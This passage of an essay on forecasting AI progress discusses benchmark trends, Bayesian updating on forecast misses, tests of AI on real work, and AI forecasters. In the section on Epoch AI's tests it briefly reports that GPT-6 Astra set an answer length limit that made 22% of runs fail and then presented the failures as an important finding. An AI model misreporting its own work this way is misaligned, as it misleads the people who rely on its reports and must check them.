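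Forecasters who did follow the trends had to decide which one to believe. Todd had hedged between the slower trend and the faster one, and reports better accuracy after dropping the compromise. A midpoint may describe a future nobody expects. Someone who thinks FrontierMath scores are equally likely to reach 60% or 96% might answer 78%, which will be wrong by 18 points in both cases. A forecast with two peaks would express that belief, but published forecasts are usually medians, which can't.

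### Gradual progress on ordinary work

Some of the abruptness comes from the tests themselves. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) used more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of job tasks. 41 language models attempted realistic examples, and people with experience of the work rated the results from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits.

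The "crashing waves" in the title are sudden gains, in which models go from nearly always failing at a kind of task to nearly always succeeding. Mertens and colleagues found little sign of them. In the second quarter of 2024, the best models succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded just over 70% of the time. They had improved by a similar amount on shorter and longer tasks.

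Success also fell only slowly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which takes a 70% chance down to about 64%. If a long task were a chain of ten short ones, each with an independent 70% chance, the model would complete all ten only 3% of the time. But METR found that success fell steeply with length on its software and research tasks. Grading may explain much of the difference, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, while a manager may accept a report with a weak paragraph.

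Because the curve is flat, a small gain in success rate corresponds to a large gain in task length. Doubling a task's length costs about 0.08 in log-odds, and the models gained about 0.35 a year. The task length at which they reach a given success rate therefore doubled about every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's trend. The same results can be reported as a rise of ten points in 15 months or as a more than thirtyfold increase in task length. Both are correct, but readers who see only the first will think AI is improving much more slowly than readers who see only the second.

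The study covers only tasks where GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, so it leaves out purely physical work and work that AI can't help with. Its data end in 2025, before the large gains in mathematics. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 and call this an upper bound because it assumes that the recent pace continues. Forecasters who treated the recent pace as a ceiling in early 2025 mostly underestimated progress.

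A 70% success rate may have little effect on employment for some time. Three results in ten need editing or redoing, and the employer doesn't know in advance which three, so workers stay on to check them all, though their jobs change. A forecaster who expects redundancies from the 70% figure will predict them too early, for the same reason Hinton did.

Log-odds may also explain why driverless cars took so long after they looked almost ready. Going from 50% to 99% is a gain of 4.6, and going from 99% to 99.99% is another 4.6. If progress is steady on this scale, a car that completes 99 trips in 100 without help is only halfway between one that completes half its trips and one that fails once in 10,000. Reliability at that level is also hard to measure. American drivers have roughly one death for every 80 million miles, so a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to be 95%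 confident that its cars had a lower death rate. No company had driven anything close to that distance without a human driver when Musk and Ford named their dates.

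## What the errors imply about timelines

Forecasters underestimated AI on most benchmarks, which might suggest that human-level AI will also arrive sooner than they expect. The argument is that AI is improving faster than they thought, so it will match people at every task sooner, and that their dates are too late because they have not allowed for this.

The claim that forecasters expected AI progress too late is well supported for language and mathematics but weak for physical work, where several forecasts were too early. How much these errors should change anyone's view of when human-level AI will arrive is a separate question that depends partly on arithmetic.

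### How far a miss should move a belief

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace and a 70% chance that the gains soon tail off. AI then achieves something, such as gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, that the forecaster would have given a 40% chance if the pace continued and a 5% chance if the gains tailed off. The achievement is eight times as likely if the pace continues, so the odds that it continues go from 30:70 to 240:70, and the forecaster's probability rises from 30% to 77%.

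Four such results would multiply the odds by 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 and leave the forecaster 99.9% sure of the fast world. Four test results should not make anyone that sure about the future of AI. The multiplication is valid only if the results are independent within each world, meaning that learning one gives no information about the others. If the four always arrived together, the last three would add nothing and the belief would stay at 77%.

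Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They use an approximate formula for how many independent answers a group of related ones is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of answers and ρ is the average correlation between them. Four results with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about one and a half.

| Four results counted as | Odds multiplied by | Belief in the fast world |
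|---|---|---|
| 1 independent event | 8 | 77% |
| 1.5 | 23 | 91% |
| 2 | 64 | 96% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 99.9% |

Nobody has measured the right correlation, so the 91% is only an illustration. It also depends on the 5% chance given to the result in a slow world. Benchmark scores can still rise quickly for a year in a slow world. If the forecaster should have given the result a 15% chance there, belief in a fast world rises only to 53% after one event and 65% after one and a half.

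Events that did not happen are also evidence. If the forecaster had given an event the same 40% and 5%, and it did not happen, the odds on the fast world would fall by a factor of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. It takes four or five such failures to cancel one success. Counting the mathematics results but not the failure on laundry overstates the case for the fast world, though probably not by enough to reverse it.

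### Why benchmark results move together

Nearly all the benchmarks test the same few general-purpose models. When a company trains a better model, usually with more computing power, its scores in mathematics, coding and reading tend to rise together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses an index that puts results from many benchmarks on a common scale. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

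Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At that rate, Astra's six-point gap amounts to only about five months of progress, so a forecaster who had foreseen its mathematics score would not have been very surprised by its coding.

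Results from different years are closer to independent, because each year's gains needed new money and new methods, and forecasters had time to learn from their last error. They are still related, since someone who thought in 2022 that spending would level off was wrong about 2023, 2024 and 2025 for the same reason each time.

### From a faster world to an earlier date

Being nearly certain that we are in the fast world substantially changes the forecast for HLMI only if fast progress on benchmarks makes HLMI much more likely to arrive soon. Suppose HLMI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 in the fast world and 10% in the slow one. Raising the probability of the fast world from 30% to 91% then raises the overall chance from 25% to about 55%. But if the chances are 30% and 15%, because some kinds of work will be hard to automate for reasons that have little to do with benchmarks, the overall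 chance rises only from about 20% to 29%.

Because HLMI requires AI to master every task, faster progress on most of them may not bring it any closer. Suppose AI were on course to master nine of ten kinds of work around 2032 and the tenth, caring for frail people at home, in 2045. If it masters the first nine in 2027 instead, HLMI still arrives in 2045, unless something also speeds up the tenth. Automated research could do that, because AI that improves AI or designs better robots would bring the hard tasks closer too.

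Progress towards automated research is therefore better evidence about timelines than another saturated benchmark, but the evidence on that progress is mixed. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, finds that early evidence from a new evaluation suggests that AI cannot yet do this. According to OpenAI figures reported by iXBT, the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. Its researchers also say that people still supplied most of the key ideas behind its latest models, though one who works on the early stage of training credited an agent with important ideas.

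Forecasters may have already allowed for their errors. The surveyed researchers moved their HLMI date from 2059 to 2042 between the summer of 2022 and December 2024, so cutting more years because of the misses of 2022 would count much of that evidence twice. A better reason to expect the date to move is that the researchers gave it before the Olympiad gold medal and before AI solved open problems in 2026. Updating on those results doesn't require assuming that the researchers were biased.

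### Moving the dates earlier

Some people would go further and shift even fresh forecasts, because the errors were mostly in the same direction. Todd makes the strongest case from recent data. Among the groups Todd scored, the leaders of AI companies were almost the only ones who were too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Even *AI 2027*, a deliberately aggressive scenario, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

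Simple extrapolation also has a good record, since neither the experts nor the superforecasters in the XPT beat a rule that continued the current trend. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for the present case, but Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts think this method fails in AI. It may have been better to start from a big idea, such as scaling laws, and follow it.

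There is no trend line for human-level AI. A forecaster can reliably extrapolate a benchmark score, a budget or the length of task that AI can complete, but must then guess the point on that line at which human-level AI arrives. Todd's rule, which stretches company leaders' timelines by up to a factor of three, has the same weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that some leaders expected general AI within one to four years of early 2026. The rule turns that into a range from 2027 to 2038, but it worked for claims about the next few months and may not work for this one.

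The best objection to a shift is that the run of misses could be bad luck. According to Astral Codex Ten, some experts treat everything from 2022 to 2026 as "one big correlated failure" and expect forecasts to be less one-sided in future. If progress had a 30% chance of slowing down each year, there would still be a 17% chance of five years without a slowdown. In that case, careful forecasters who allowed for a slowdown would have looked too cautious every year.

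This argument is weaker because forecasters were still underestimating AI in 2026, after four years of warnings. That summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI seems to have solved one in September. Adjusting forecasts toward faster progress still seems justified for mathematics and software, with a smaller adjustment for dates that depend on AI doing every kind of work.

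### Leaving the forecasts alone

In 2023 Alexander argued against any such correction. The forecasters he knew, in the surveys, on Metaculus and at Open Philanthropy, had already thought hard about whether they were biased, and in which direction. A reader who adjusts the forecasts replaces hundreds of people's judgments about possible errors with one made on the spot. He also noticed that people use uncertainty selectively. When told that a forecast of 10 to 40 years is unreliable, some conclude that AI must be further off because forecasters fall for hype, and others that it must be closer because forecasters are slow to notice change.

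He therefore accepted the range, which put the arrival of AI that can do anything a person can do between 2033 and 2063. He thought throwing the forecasts out would be worse, because people who say "we don't know" then act as if they do know.

An automatic upward correction would have worsened Steinhardt's 2023 forecast for MATH and the 2025 forecast for SWE-bench. It would have improved the 2023 forecast for MMLU, the 2025 forecasts for Cybench and company revenue, and most of the forecasts for 2026 that have resolved so far. Judging by these cases, the correction would have helped overall, but much less than one would expect from the famous misses alone.

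If forecasters had fully corrected for a known bias, their errors should not keep going in the same direction. Alexander seems to have changed his view on this. In 2026 he calls AI "a forecasting anomaly", where techniques that work in every other field seem to fail. His warning about selective doubt is still sound, and it applies to people who now quote every underestimate and forget about driverless cars. But a correction based on a scored record is better founded than a hunch, and in 2023 there was hardly any record to use.

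### Widening the range

Another response is to keep the central date but express less confidence in it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, comes close to this. It advises governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. It suggests observable triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

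Widening a range is less neutral than it sounds. Suppose a forecaster's median for HLMI is 18 years away and the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates.

| 80% range | Chance within 5 years | Chance of more than 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 54 years | 7% | 12% |
| 3.6 to 90 years | 15% | 21% |

The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has not moved, but the forecast chance of HLMI within five years has more than doubled. For a government deciding whether to prepare now, this matters more than a shift of a few years in the median would. The forecast chance of a very long wait has risen nearly as much, which also matters to a pension fund.

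However, if the errors mostly ran one way, widening the range equally on both sides ignores their direction, which is the most informative thing about them. It adds as much weight to 2100 as to 2030, though nothing since 2020 has made 2100 look more likely. Very wide ranges are also hard to act on, and they let forecasters avoid being proved wrong.

Most of the probability added by widening a timeline range should go to early dates. A defender of a symmetrical range can reasonably answer that the direction of the errors comes from perhaps two or three independent surprises, too few to show how far the median should move, and that forecasters are overconfident in other exercises too. But those points support a lopsided range better than a symmetrical one.

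### Testing AI on work

Others think benchmarks are the wrong measure. If AI passes exams that were designed to be passable but fails at jobs, forecasters who were wrong about the exams may still have been right about jobs.

Epoch AI graded six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, using the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

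Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those results had an employee submitted it, so the work is not 65% automated. The easy requirements may also account for most of the 65%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs produced nothing, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person checking the work has to catch such mistakes, which can take as long as doing the experiment properly.

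Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks make AI look more capable than it is. Benchmark designers usually want to distinguish this year's models from last year's, and have little interest in comparing them with a competent employee. They choose tasks that a computer can grade. Companies also sometimes train models on problems similar to those in the benchmarks.

A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that again none of the six newer models met the standard, not even the two that led Epoch AI's benchmark index. Even the highest benchmark scores available did not mean that a model could do the work acceptably.

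Scores on tests of real work are rising, however. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, according to a reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the share AI completed to a professional standard rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months. That gain of 2.0 in log-odds is faster than almost any estimate of progress on FrontierMath in 2025. Part of the gain came from letting agents operate graphical programs and having a second agent criticise their work. The starting score also represented only six completed projects, so the rate of improvement is uncertain.

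Hong and colleagues had to drop one of their tasks, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow. Each would contribute little to the economy until the model's work is good enough to use without checking, and then a lot. On that view, the gap between models' benchmark results and their usefulness at work is a delay. Nobody knows how long the delay is, and it probably differs by task. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a model's training but only 25% of those that involved writing the code to run models for users.

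The gap is a good reason not to infer a date for HLMI directly from a benchmark, but it is weak evidence that the date is far away. Many people underestimated progress on both kinds of test, and a measure that starts near zero and grows sixfold in eight months should worry a forecaster who is relying on the lag.

### Why nobody has scored a timeline

Only timelines whose dates have passed, like Simon's, have proved wrong so far. Even a probability for a nearby year is hard to judge while the event has not happened. In the XPT, for example, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave 1% and experts gave 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

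If Bostrom does so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to one. Forecasters who expect AI late therefore gain little from each year without it, while those who expect it early can be proved right all at once. When HLMI arrives, we can score each forecaster on it only once, so a lucky guess will look the same as a good method.

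An alternative is to trust people who do well on questions that resolve sooner, but this works only if short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy. The XPT could not test that directly, only whether short-run accuracy correlated with beliefs about long-run risks, and the correlation was close to zero. The study could have missed a weak relationship, because even with all 169 participants it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.21 or more, and many had dropped out.

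A zero correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs also leaves open whether accurate short-run forecasters will be accurate in the long run. It means only that they agree with one another about the long run no more than other people do. The ten best forecasters on 2024's benchmarks would not have shared a distinctive view about 2100, so benchmark errors cannot be used to choose which camp's dates to adopt. The errors are evidence about the pace of AI, as in the worked example, and the camps can accept that evidence and still disagree about how much of human work remains.

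When the Institute's next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, researchers will be able to compare accuracy over two or three years with accuracy over five to eight. That will be a step towards learning whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy. Astral Codex Ten mentions one study of forecasts that ran for 25 years, but the forecasters were all human.

### AI systems as forecasters

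By late 2026 AI systems were about as good as the best people at general forecasting questions, so they might help get around the shortage of unbiased human forecasters. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth in the seasonal contest, which has hundreds of entrants (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). These systems combine several language models, which look up the news, collect data and exchange arguments about the answer.

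Direct contests are slightly less favourable to them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points a question in spring 2025 and by 0.26 in summer 2026, a lead that chance could easily produce. Four professionals still beat every individual bot.

The bots may also get some of their accuracy from prediction markets. Many ForecastBench questions come from these markets, and forecasters can see the current price. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on the site did worse than the price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment complains that nobody has checked whether the top systems forecast independently or just repeat the market price. If they repeat it, their forecasts about AI will include the market's errors.

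AI forecasters' method has a related weakness. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, says their great advantage is that they can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies, which people seldom have time to do. This approach works very well for elections, but it may have failed in forecasts about AI.

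The Millennium Prize forecast looks like an example. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 26 years since the prizes began. Laplace's rule, a standard formula for forecasting from such a record, gives a (1 + 1)/(26 + 2), or about 7%, chance of a solution in any given year. In the summer, with half of 2026 gone, top human and AI forecasters gave 5%, only a little higher than the rule implies for the remaining months. They seem to have given very little weight to how fast AI was improving at mathematics.

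Asking a system to adopt a different outlook does not help much. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI asked to think like someone who expects rapid progress raises all its estimates about AI without working out what would follow. Conditional questions, such as whether a policy would help if superintelligence arrived by 2030, are also a problem. When the Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions.

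AI is only one of several subjects, alongside health and geopolitics, in the benchmark that produced Wilson's results (Metaculus, 2026). The Metaculus Cup's question on whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres was about politics rather than AI's abilities. Nobody appears to have published a separate score for AI forecasters on questions about those abilities, and the few examples that people quote suggest that their forecasts, like everyone else's, were too slow.

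Developers could run part of such a test now. They already give their systems old snapshots of the news and ask them to forecast events that have since happened, and they could do the same with benchmark results from 2024 and 2025. The underlying model must not have seen those results in training, so they would need an older model than the ones that matched people in 2026. To test current systems fairly, they would have to ask them now about AI in 2027 and wait for the results.
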